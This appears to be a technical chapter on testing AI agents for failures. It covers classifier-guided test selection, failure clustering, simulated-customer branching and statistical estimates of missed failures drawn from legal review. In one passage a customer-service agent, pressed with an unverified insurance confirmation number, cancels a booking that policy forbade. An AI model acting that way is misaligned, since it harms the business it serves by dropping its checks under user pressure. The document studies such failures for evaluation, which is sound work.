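IRTest adjusts the classifiers' weights by first training a copy of each classifier on the new results, correcting for the oversampling of flagged states. It averages the copies using the old weights, then looks for new weights that bring the average of the original classifiers as close as possible to that of the copies on the tested states. The classifiers that needed the least correction should gain weight. This procedure fits only three weights, so it needs far fewer results than retraining.

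Yang and colleagues compared retraining and reweighting after 150,000 tests, with the threshold at 0.5 and ε at 5%. The failing shares in the table come from the formula, and the figures for random testing are upper limits, calculated as for the pursuit game.

| | Pursuit | Navigation | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tests that fail | at most 3% | at most 8% | at most 10% |
| Retrained classifier: tests that fail | 30% | 68% | 43% |
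| Retrained classifier: recall | 14% | 44% | 16% |
| Reweighted classifiers: tests that fail | 8% | 38% | 17% |
| Reweighted classifiers: recall | 71% | 80% | 61% |

The retrained classifier seems far better only if recall is ignored. In the pursuit game, the reweighted classifiers flag about 18 times as many states at the same threshold, so the comparison is between a strict selection of states and a loose one. It is little evidence of which classifier ranks states better.

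Yang and colleagues also set each threshold so that recall was 50%. The order then reversed, and the reweighted classifiers gave the highest failure rate. At this recall, the retrained classifier's precision was 9.4% in the pursuit game, compared with 31.5% at a threshold of 0.5. It was 64% in the navigation game and 22% for the walker. All three values are still higher than before testing, when precision at the same recall was 6.2%, 11.5% and 15.1%.

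### What the small-budget results depend on

With 10,000 tests, reweighting beat retraining in all three environments, by 40%, 154% and 7% in average precision. But the two methods started from different material. Retraining began with one classifier from another agent, while the mixture included a classifier trained on labels from the tested agent itself. The table shows how much that matters:

| Average precision | Pursuit | Navigation | Walker |
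|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier from another agent, before testing | 0.081 | 0.119 | 0.182 |
| The same classifier, retrained over 10,000 tests | 0.104 | 0.213 | 0.208 |
| Equal mixture of three classifiers, before testing | 0.129 | 0.468 | 0.195 |
| The mixture, reweighted over 10,000 tests | 0.146 | 0.541 | 0.223 |
| The tested agent's own classifier, before testing | 0.151 | 0.668 | 0.214 |

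In both games, the equal mixture outperformed the retrained classifier before any tests were run. Reweighting improved the mixture further, and after 150,000 tests it had given the right classifier between 92.5% and 100% of the weight. This is good evidence that the procedure can identify a suitable classifier among unsuitable ones, but poor evidence that it would help a tester with few runs, because such a tester would seldom have a classifier trained on many labels from the agent under test. In the games, using that classifier alone would have worked better than the mixture did after 10,000 tests. Yang and colleagues advise using the mixture only if it contains at least one good classifier or if its classifiers combine into a good one.

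Ten thousand tests is also a generous idea of a small budget, and with a physical robot it would be out of the question.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the choice of method and threshold depends on the test budget and on how urgently the tester needs to cover the space. They consider recall more important when tests are few, but favour precision when tests are plentiful, because the randomly chosen tests will eventually reach the rest of the space.

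The second half of this advice is right only for some purposes. In the invented example, with 500 tests and ε = 5%, lowering the threshold from middle to loose cuts the expected number of failures found from 57 to 17, which is worse for someone collecting failures to repair an agent. But if a rare kind of failure has only five cases, all between the two thresholds, the chance that 500 tests find any of them is about 0.1% at the middle threshold and about 38% at the loose one. The loose threshold is therefore better for a tester who needs to find every kind of failure.

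### Counting kinds of failure

Measuring coverage requires a list of the kinds of failure, which testers rarely have in advance. Biagiola and Tonella get one by clustering, in which an algorithm groups similar failures. They cluster both the starting states and the agent's behaviour, because very different starting states can lead to the same crash. By this measure, the failures Indago found were about 78% more diverse than those from best-of-n sampling, and the behaviours were 74% more diverse.

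Two numbers can summarise a clustering. Cluster coverage is the share of clusters in which a method found at least one failure. Entropy measures how evenly its failures are spread. If a share pᵢ of them falls in cluster i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

The minus sign makes the result positive, since the logarithm of a share below 1 is negative. H is 0 when all the failures are in one cluster. With k clusters, H is highest when every cluster holds the same number of failures, and it then equals ln k. Dividing H by ln k therefore puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

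Cluster coverage and scaled entropy can rank two methods differently. Suppose method A finds 60 failures, with 54 of one kind and two of each of three others. Method B finds 20, split 10, 5, 5 and 0 across the same four kinds. A has a cluster coverage of 100% and a scaled entropy of 0.31, while B has 75% and 0.75. A is better for a tester who wants an example of each kind. Its extra failures of the common kind lower its entropy, but the tester still has examples of all four kinds.

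The number of clusters can change the verdict as well. Suppose a coarser clustering merges the two rarest kinds, and a finer one splits the common kind into ten varieties, of which A found three and B found seven:

| Clusters | A's cluster coverage | B's cluster coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 13 | 46% | 69% |
| 80, one for each failure | 75% | 25% |

Cluster coverage is 100% for every method when there are very few clusters, and it only measures which method found more failures when each failure has its own cluster. In between, the methods' ranking depends on how finely the algorithm divides the failures, so a diversity result from a single number of clusters deserves caution. A tester can repeat the comparison with several numbers of clusters and trust the result if the ranking stays the same.

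However the clusters are chosen, the algorithm can only group failures that someone has found, so the total omits any kind that every method missed. A cluster coverage of 100% therefore means only that a method found every known kind.

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) clusters the failures of question-answering language models by how the model fails as well as by what the question is about. It adds a description of the error to each failed question before clustering, because otherwise two different algebra mistakes would be grouped together. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds dense groups and treats isolated cases as noise. This avoids setting an arbitrary number of clusters, but it would discard a rare kind of failure that has appeared only once.

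They also propose a score for a set of failures that avoids the weakness of entropy. Each kind earns one point per failure, up to a limit m, so further repeats don't change the score. With m = 1, the score is the number of kinds found, and A beats B four to three. With m = 5, B wins 15 to 11 because it has more evidence about the two middling kinds. The tester can set m to the number of examples a developer needs to understand a fault.

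Huang and colleagues' search adjusts its exploratory share as it runs. It divides its attempts between a broad mode, which writes questions on neglected topics, and a local mode, which varies a question already tried. It favours the mode that has produced more failures per attempt, but gives a bonus to the one it has used less. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the broad mode got 36% of the attempts on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and 76% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. If the best share varies this much between tests for one model, a single recommended ε is unlikely to suit every agent.

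### Rewarding distance from earlier tests

Three methods from 2026 try to spread tests over different kinds of failure during testing. The simplest is in *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026), which tests vision-language-action models in simulation. The robot has to pick up one of seven objects, such as an apple or a sponge, and the test state specifies the object, its position and its orientation.

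Their starting point is adaptive random testing. For each test, the tester generates some random candidates, measures how far each is from the nearest state already tested, and runs the one that is farthest away. Kanwal and colleagues add a failure classifier, which they retrain after every test. In the "sorting" version, the tester goes through the candidates from the most distant to the least and runs the first one that the classifier expects to fail. In the "weighted" version, the tester runs the candidate with the highest value of

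α × predicted chance of failure + (1 − α) × distance,

with distance scaled from 0 to 1. The weight α is the number of the current test divided by the total, up to 0.85. In a series of 200 tests, distance therefore dominates early on, and the classifier has 85% of the weight from test 170.

The table gives the share of tests that failed and, after the slash, the share of the seven objects with at least one failure. The sorting and weighted versions here use a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

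| Robot model | Random | Distance only | Sorting | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% / 96.1% | 38.0% / 98.6% | 60.0% / 92.9% | 59.6% / 98.6% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% / 95.7% | 36.5% / 95.8% | 65.3% / 84.8% | 62.8% / 97.1% |
| π0 | 54.0% / 95.7% | 55.5% / 100% | 68.8% / 100% | 73.7% / 100% |
| OpenVLA-7b | 95.3% / 100% | 95.7% / 100% | 97.0% / 100% | 97.5% / 98.6% |

Distance alone added at most 1.5 percentage points to the failure rate, so nearly all of the gain came from the classifier. On GR00T-N1.6, sorting found about 131 failures in 200 tests, compared with 71 for random testing, but the failures it found involved fewer of the objects. The weighted version found about five fewer failures than sorting and covered almost every object. On π0 it found more failures than sorting, so including distance in the score doesn't always reduce the number found.

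Whether sorting finds a wider range of failures depends on whether failures are grouped by object or by position. Kanwal and colleagues also measured how much of the table the failed runs covered. On GR00T-N1.6, this was 83.0% with sorting, 82.5% with weighting and 78.2% with random tests, so sorting covered the most positions even though it missed the most objects.

Counting how many of the seven objects had failures is a coarse measure when over a third of random tests fail. Random testing already found failures with nearly all seven, which left little room for improvement. The method also can't start learning until the test results include both a pass and a failure. At the 0.2% base rate of the invented example, 200 random tests have a 67% chance of containing no failures, in which case the tester would only maximise distance.

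### Using a cheaper system to look for new regions

Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, assume that the tester has a cheap substitute for the agent, such as a simulator for a physical robot. The substitute's failures are only a hint, since some will not occur on the real system. Each round of testing has four steps:

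1. Group the states tested so far into clusters, and keep the candidates that are far from every cluster or lie between clusters.
2. Estimate each remaining candidate's risk from a classifier trained on the real results, adjusted by the substitute's results for similar states.
3. Discard candidates whose estimated risk is below a chosen severity.
4. Divide the rest into as many clusters as there are runs in the round, and run the state nearest the centre of each.

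The adjustment in the second step is a control variate, a standard way to reduce noise in an average. Around each candidate, the tester takes n states with both a predicted risk y and a substitute result z, and k more states with only a substitute result. The estimate is

average of (y − βz) over the n states + β × average of z over the k states.

If the n states happen to look unusually risky on the substitute, the formula lowers the estimate. With the best choice of β, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ²k/(n + k), where ρ is the correlation between predicted risks and substitute results. A correlation of 0.5 can remove up to 25% of the variance, while a correlation of 0.15 can remove only up to about 2%. The adjustment doesn't correct the error of a classifier that is wrong on average.

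The results are consistent with these limits. On KITTI, a set of real driving images paired with computer-made copies, the correlation was about 0.5, and using the substitute raised the share of tests that failed from 17% to 24%. On nuPlan, where the agent is a motion planner for a car, the correlation in failing regions was about 0.15. The share of tests that failed was 32% with the substitute and 35% without it, although using the substitute produced slightly more spread-out failures.

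Parashar and colleagues also removed the parts of the method that promote variety. On KITTI this gave:

| Version | Tests that fail | Severe failures | Spread of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24% | 3% | 0.78 |
| Without clustering each round | 22% | 1% | 0.58 |
| Without the search for new regions | 30% | 2% | 0.60 |
| Without either | 32% | 1% | 0.48 |
| Search for new regions only | 11% | 2% | 0.91 |

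Seeking variety lowered the yield by eight failures per 100 tests, a quarter of what the tester could have found. Looking only for new regions lowered it by 21. The full method found the most severe failures, but the percentages are too small to matter much.

Spread here is the average squared distance between failures, which isn't the same as the number of kinds of failure. If half the failures lie at one end of a line of length 1 and half at the other, the average squared distance is 0.5. If they are spread evenly along the line, it is 0.17. The measure therefore scores two distant clumps higher than an even spread that may contain many more kinds of failure.

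On the nuPlan task, 32% of the method's 170 tests failed, compared with 21% to 23% for random choice. This is an increase of about half, less than the doubling that the paper's summary gives as its best case. In 30 tests on a real four-legged robot following speed commands, the method found failures in 60% of cases and its strongest rival, BAMS, in 50%. Severe failures occurred in 20% of the method's tests, while BAMS found none. Parashar and colleagues repeated this comparison only twice. They also used 2,000 simulated runs of about two seconds each, which are not counted in the number of failures per real test.

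### Branching conversations

Language-model agents that serve customers need a different approach, because much of the variety comes from what the customer says during the run. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) tests such agents with DIVERT, which uses a second language model to play the customer. DIVERT saves the complete state of each conversation before every customer message. A language model then picks the message whose replacement would change the agent's behaviour most, and writes three alternatives that keep the customer's aim. DIVERT resumes the conversation from the state saved before that message, using the alternative least similar to the original.

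In one conversation, the agent correctly refused to cancel a flight booking because the customer couldn't show any insurance. DIVERT went back and had the customer supply a confirmation number for the insurance. The agent then cancelled the booking, even though the airline's records showed no insurance.

DIVERT has no failure classifier or threshold, and its kinds of failure are the tasks in the benchmark, τ-bench. The fairest comparison holds the number of conversations constant. With OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B as the agent and six conversations for each airline task, running all six in full exposed failures in 40 tasks and produced 15.2 failures per 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model generates). Running two in full and four as branches exposed failures in 43 tasks and produced 18.2 failures per 100,000 tokens.

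That is a gain of 20% per token. The gain per test is smaller. If there were 50 airline tasks, about 55% of conversations failed in the ordinary procedure and about 60% failed with branching. The rest of the gain comes from not repeating the start of each conversation, which cut the agent's output for a branch by 20% on average.

A test of the separate parts shows how efficiency and coverage can come apart. Nakash and colleagues gave every version 12 conversations per task and averaged the results over the airline, retail and telecom tasks:

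| Version | Failures per 100,000 tokens | Tasks with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 full conversations | 13.6 | 78 |
| 8 full, 4 branches with no new message | 15.1 | 75 |
| The same, with a newly written message | 15.8 | 80 |
| The same, choosing the least similar message | 16.2 | 81 |

Restarting from a critical point found more failures for the same amount of output, but in fewer tasks, because the tester kept returning to similar conversations. Using new customer messages more than made up for the lost tasks. Choosing the least similar message added only one more task, which could be chance.

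Some of these failures may be caused by the simulated customer, not the agent. When another language model checked the airline conversations, it judged that 28% of the original customer messages and 25% of the rewritten ones did not pursue the task's purpose. Branching didn't make the problem worse, but a tester would have to read the failed conversations before counting them against the agent.

### What breadth costs when failures are rare

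Variety did not reduce the yield much in these experiments. It lowered the yield by 2.5 failures per 100 tests on GR00T-N1.6 and by eight on KITTI, and in the airline conversations it came with a higher yield. But all of these agents failed often, so a test in a new region still had a good chance of finding a failure.

In the invented example, working down the ranking for 500 runs finds about 85 failures. If the tester instead spends the last 100 runs on random states from the 4,000 between the middle and loose thresholds, those runs find about 1.5 failures instead of seven. If one kind of failure occurs in five of those 4,000 states, the 100 random runs have about a 12% chance of finding at least one case.

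Spreading the runs evenly hardly improves that chance. Suppose the tester sorts the 4,000 states into 100 groups of 40 similar ones and runs one from each. If all five cases lie in the same group, the chance of finding one is 5 in 40, or 12.5%. To be sure of finding one, the tester would need groups of no more than five states, which would take 800 runs. For a kind of failure hidden anywhere below the middle threshold, it would take 19,800 runs.

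## Estimating the missed failures and resetting the threshold

After running all 1,000 states above the middle threshold of the invented example and seeing 120 failures, the tester knows the precision but not the recall, because the 99,000 unflagged states have not been run. Recall would be 100% if the agent passed in all of them and 0.1% if it failed in all of them.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) turns this comparison into a proof that covers any method that uses only the results of flagged states to set an upper limit on the number of missed failures. If the limit has to be correct 95% of the time whatever the agent does, it must be as high as the number of unflagged states at least 95% of the time. Running more of the flagged states doesn't change this. A recall figure from held-out data is better than nothing,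 but in the example it is based on only 20 failures.

### Sampling the unflagged states

The tester therefore has to run a random sample of unflagged states. Lawyers use a similar check, called an elusion test, in technology-assisted review, where a classifier picks out the documents likely to matter to a lawsuit. They read those documents, and a random sample of the rest to check for any the classifier missed. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines elusion as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. For a tester, this is the failure rate among unflagged states. Courts sometimes require the test. In a patent dispute, a January 2023 order required Deal Genius to sample the documents that its search terms had not matched, according to the decision published by FindLaw.

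The law firm Sidley quotes a broader definition from the same dispute, in which the sample also includes documents that matched a search term but were judged irrelevant by a reviewer. The equivalent for a tester is a flagged state that the agent passed. Those states also need checking if the agent can pass by luck or the test can miss a failure.

Suppose the tester runs a random 3,000 of the 99,000 unflagged states, which takes 25 hours, and two fail. Each sampled state represents 33 unflagged states, so the estimate is 66 missed failures and a recall of 120/186, or about 65%. With only two failures in the sample, this estimate is imprecise. The 95% interval for missed failures is about 8 to 238, so recall could be anywhere from about 33% to 94%.

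A tester who only needs to rule out low recall can put the whole 5% chance of error on one side. The exact calculation that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give for sampling without replacement then puts the number of missed failures at about 205 at most, and recall at 37% or more.

The estimate of recall also tends to be too high. In *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, Webber (2012) describes a document collection with a true recall of 25%, where the average estimate is 31% when reviewers sample 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents. In the invented example, the average estimate would be about 64%, against a true recall of 60%. About one sample in twelve would contain none of the 80 missed failures, so the estimated recall would be 100%.

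The elusion test can miss errors at other stages. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, point out that the recalls of successive screens multiply, so screens with recalls of 70%, 80% and 75% together find only 42% of the relevant documents. Similarly, if a classifier has 60% recall and the tester's automatic check recognises only 90% of the failures passed to it, the tester finds 54% of all failures. The elusion test would still put recall at about 60%, because the check misses the same share of failures in the sample.

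Grossman and Cormack also warn that reviewers who know how a document was classified may let that influence their judgment, and there is no limit to how large the resulting error could be. When a person or a language model decides whether a run failed, the tester should mix flagged and unflagged runs and hide which ones were flagged.

### When the sample contains no failures

Even if none of the 3,000 sampled states had failed, the tester could not conclude that recall was perfect. If the failure rate among unflagged states is p, the chance that n random states all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when np is about 3, so after n passes in a row, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. With 3,000 passes the limit is 0.1%, which still allows about 99 missed failures and a recall as low as 55%.

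The elusion rate can be very low even when recall is poor, because the unflagged pool is so large. Two failures in a sample of 3,000 give an elusion rate of 0.07%, but the tester may still have missed a third or more of all failures. For a time, legal reviewers often used samples of 2,399 documents, which estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls this an "odd fixation". In the invented example, two percentage points of the unflagged pool is 1,980 states, ten times the total number of failures. Grossman and Cormack conclude that samples of 385 or even 2,400 may reveal a major failure of the search but can't guarantee its success.

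Webber notes that people who evaluate their own work and report only a point estimate have a reason to keep the sample small, since a smaller sample is less likely to turn up a miss. Reporting an interval removes this incentive, because the interval widens as the sample shrinks.

To show that recall is at least 90%, the tester in the example would have to rule out more than 13 missed failures. This takes a random sample of about 19,000 states with no failures among them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no other procedure can do much better. If the unflagged pool has N₀ states, ruling out m or more missed failures takes on the order of N₀/m runs, even when the tester can use earlier results to choose each state. In the example, a tester who wants 95% confidence and a 90% chance of success when the pool has no failures needs at least about 6,000 runs on average. The proof compares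 a pool with no failures to one in which m failures are hidden at random. A tester who has run few states will probably have missed all m failures and so can't tell the pools apart.

### Sampling by score

The tester can often get a narrower interval from the same number of runs by dividing the unflagged states into groups (strata) by score and sampling each stratum separately. In Webber's estimate, if a stratum has N states and r of the n sampled ones fail, it contains about Nr/n failures, and the tester adds up these figures across strata. Stratifying helps if failure rates differ between strata, and it helps more if the tester takes extra samples where outcomes vary most.

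In the invented example, 4,000 unflagged states lie between the middle and loose thresholds, and 95,000 lie below the loose one. Suppose the tester runs 1,000 from the first stratum and 2,000 from the second. The most likely result is about 15 failures in the first and none in the second, which gives an estimate of 60 missed failures.

Webber recommends a Bayesian method for the interval. For each stratum, a computer repeatedly draws a number of failures that would be plausible given the sample, works out recall from the total, and takes the middle 95% of the results. The table applies it to both designs:

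| How the tester spends 3,000 runs | Failures seen | Missed failures, estimate | 95% interval | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 99,000 | 2 | 66 | 14–210 | 36–90% |
| 1,000 from the upper stratum, 2,000 from the lower | 15 and 0 | 60 | 43–182 | 40–74% |

The stratified interval is about 30% narrower, and most of its remaining width comes from the lower stratum, where the tester found no failures. With the simple sample, the Bayesian interval is a little narrower than the exact one because its coverage is right only on average over many cases.

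Stratifying can be worse for a tester who needs a strict guarantee. The simplest way to get one is to calculate an upper limit on missed failures in each stratum with 97.5% confidence and add the two limits. In the example, the total is about 268 missed failures, compared with 205 for the simple sample, because adding the limits covers the case where the samples from both strata contain unusually few failures.

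### Reusing exploratory runs

A tester who has already run some states below the threshold can include them in the estimate if they were selected at random with known probabilities. The randomly selected states in an IRTest campaign meet this condition. The tester then weights each run by N/n for its stratum.

Suppose the tester had earlier run 400 random states from the upper stratum and seen six failures. Suppose also that both failures in the elusion sample came from that stratum, which would contain about 121 of the sample's 3,000 states. The tester then has eight failures in 521 runs from the upper stratum and none in 2,879 runs from the lower one. Each run is weighted by the number of states it represents, about 7.7 in the upper stratum and 33 in the lower, so the estimate is 61 missed failures and a recall of 66%. Without the weights, eight failures in 3,400 runs would give an estimate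 of 233 missed failures and a recall of 34%.

The tester can't estimate how many failures remain from runs that a search proposed, or that the tester chose for being far from earlier tests, because the probability of selecting those runs is unknown. Any failures they reveal still count as found. The estimate must also leave out runs of an older version of the agent, and any run whose result helped to train the current classifier or set its threshold.

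### Repeating the test until it passes

A common procedure in legal review is to read documents until few new relevant ones turn up, sample the rest, and stop if the sample contains nothing relevant. Otherwise, the reviewers add the sample to the training data, continue, and test again later. Lewis and colleagues show that this procedure is biased, because the review is most likely to end on a sample that happens to underrepresent the relevant documents that remain.

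Suppose 100 failures remain among the 99,000 unflagged states. A sample of 3,000 would miss them all 4.6% of the time, in which case the tester would wrongly claim that at most 99 remain. Five such tests, with little improvement in between, raise the chance of at least one wrong claim to 21%.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari insist that results used to redesign a classifier can't certify the new one, and that even knowing whether the old one passed counts as use. To test a retrained classifier, the tester has to draw a fresh sample or plan the repeats in advance. With two planned tests, for example, the tester can run each at 97.5% confidence. If a sample of 3,000 contains no failures, the upper limit on missed failures is then 122 instead of 99.

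Lewis and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs only one sample. Before the main review, the reviewers draw documents at random until they have a set number of relevant ones. They then work down the ranking until they have found a required number of those sampled relevant documents. For 80% recall with 95% confidence, they must find 14 of 14, 28 of 30, or 135 of 158. The same mathematics applies to setting a threshold that guarantees a minimum recall.

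In their experiments, a larger sample usually reduced the total amount of reading, because the reviewers stopped closer to the recall they wanted. For one category of news articles, the worst of 100 trials required 14 times as much reading when the sample had 14 relevant documents as when it had 30. The invented pool behaves similarly. Finding 14 failures at random takes about 7,000 runs, and the tester must then go through about 50,000 states on average. Finding 30 takes 15,000 runs, but the tester then goes through only about 26,000 states. Both totals are far above the 3,700 runs that would reach 80% recall if the tester knew where to stop.

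### Estimating what nobody has seen

An elusion test estimates the number of missed failures but gives little information about their kinds. *STADS* (2018) applies a method from ecology for estimating how many species remain unseen. The Good–Turing estimator divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests to estimate the chance that the next test reveals a new kind.

Suppose the 120 failures above the middle threshold are of three kinds, with 85, 34 and 1 cases. One kind appeared once in 1,000 runs, so the chance that another flagged run shows a new kind is about 0.1%. This estimate applies only to more runs chosen in the same way. If a fourth kind lies entirely below the threshold, it will never appear in flagged runs, and the estimate will not account for it.

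The method also applies when every run passes. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that when no test has exposed an error, the Good–Turing estimate is an upper limit on the chance that the next test will, because an error would itself be a new kind of behaviour. If 3,000 runs pass and 12 kinds of behaviour appear only once, the limit is 0.4%, which is weaker than the 0.1% from the rule of three. The estimate also has no confidence level. *STADS* cites a proof that its mean squared error is below 1/n, but for 3,000 runs that guarantees only a typical error under about 1.8 percentage points, many times the rates that matter here.

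Capture–recapture estimates the number of missed failures from the overlap between two searches. Suppose a second classifier also flags 1,000 states and finds 110 failures, compared with the first classifier's 120. If the two classifiers find failures independently, the estimated total is 120 × 110 divided by the number both found. An overlap of 66 gives the correct total of 200. But two classifiers trained on the same log will tend to recognise the same failures. If the overlap is 88, the estimate falls to 150, and the first classifier's recall appears to be 80% when it is 60%.

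*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) builds a stopping rule on a related estimate. The optimistic version stops when the best estimate of recall reaches the target, and the conservative version uses the 95% interval. Both did well in simulated document reviews, but the estimate requires a special way of selecting documents. Such estimates take little work, and a high estimate of missed failures is a warning to the tester, but a low one is weak evidence that few were missed because the calculation excludes failures that every classifier misses.

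### After the agent changes

Developers usually retrain the agent on the failures found in testing, which can make the old threshold a poor choice. Suppose retraining cuts the failures in the example from 200 to 20, while recall and the false positive rate at the middle threshold stay the same. The tester then flags about 894 states, of which 12 fail, so precision falls from 12% to about 1.3%. Finding each failure takes about 75 runs instead of eight.

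A tester willing to do 20 runs to find one failure should now use a higher threshold. Above the strict threshold, six of 96 states (6%) still fail, just over the 5% cutoff. Between the strict and middle thresholds, fewer than 1% fail.

But recall will probably fall after retraining, because the developers repaired the failures that the classifier had flagged. Suppose retraining repairs 116 of the 120 flagged failures and 64 of the 80 missed ones. Only four of the remaining 20 failures score above the threshold, so recall has fallen from 60% to 20%. The repaired states keep their high scores, so the tester still flags 1,000 states and precision is 0.4%. It is unclear how large this effect is in practice. Xu and colleagues suggest that more varied failures would help developers retrain an agent, but they did not test this.

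The old elusion sample came from the old agent, so the tester needs a new sample. In this example, a sample of 3,000 unflagged states has a 61% chance of containing none of the 16 missed failures. If it contains none, the estimated recall is 100%, although by the rule of three the true recall could be as low as 4%. When so few failures remain, the upper limit on the missed-failure rate, here 0.1%, is more useful than recall.

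### Signs that the threshold needs resetting

A falling yield is the most visible sign that the agent has changed, but yield also falls whenever a tester works down the ranking. To check whether the agent has changed, the tester can run 50 random states from above the threshold. At a precision of 12%, about six should fail. If none do, precision is probably below 6%, and the tester should measure the failure rate at several scores again before choosing a new threshold.

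The best response to failures below the threshold depends on how far down they rank. If the two failures in the elusion sample rank 1,400th and 2,100th, the tester can lower the threshold to include them, which takes 1,100 more runs and should find about 16 failures. If they rank near 60,000th, including them would take about 59,000 more runs. The classifier ranks failures of that kind too low, so it is better to add them to its training data, choose a new threshold for the retrained classifier and draw a fresh sample to check it.

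Flags can also cluster in one region. When Xu and colleagues used ten averaged copies of DreamTest to guide a genetic search on the driving task, the new failures from each search covered an average of only 1.1 groups of similar behaviour, compared with 4.8 when the same classifier ranked random roads. Clustering suggests that the tester is finding the same fault repeatedly, and raising the threshold could make the clustering worse. The tester can limit the number of runs in each region or, like Bartlett and colleagues, make variety a second aim of the search.

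### When to stop and what to report

Testing can stop when the latest batches of flagged runs contain too few failures to be worth running and a random sample of the unflagged states puts an acceptable upper limit on the failures that remain. Both conditions are needed. Grossman and Cormack observe that even a precise estimate of recall wouldn't show whether further searching was worth the effort, and a low yield near the threshold doesn't show that few failures lie below it. If the yield is low but the limit is too high, more runs from the same ranking are unlikely to help, and the tester needs a better classifier or a larger random sample.

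A test report should give the counts behind every percentage, so that readers can calculate the intervals themselves. For the invented example, it would contain:

- **Threshold:** the middle threshold, which flagged 1,000 of 100,000 states, with the date on which the tester set it and the versions of the agent and classifier.
- **Budget:** 4,000 runs, of which 1,000 were flagged states and 3,000 were unflagged, taking about 33 hours.
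- **Precision:** 12%, from 120 failures in 1,000 flagged states, with one run per state and the rule for what counts as a failure.
- **Recall:** about 65%, with a 95% interval from 33% to 94%.
- **Unflagged states:** 3,000 drawn at random from 99,000, with two failures, the number of earlier elusion tests, and the weights if the odds of selection differed between states.
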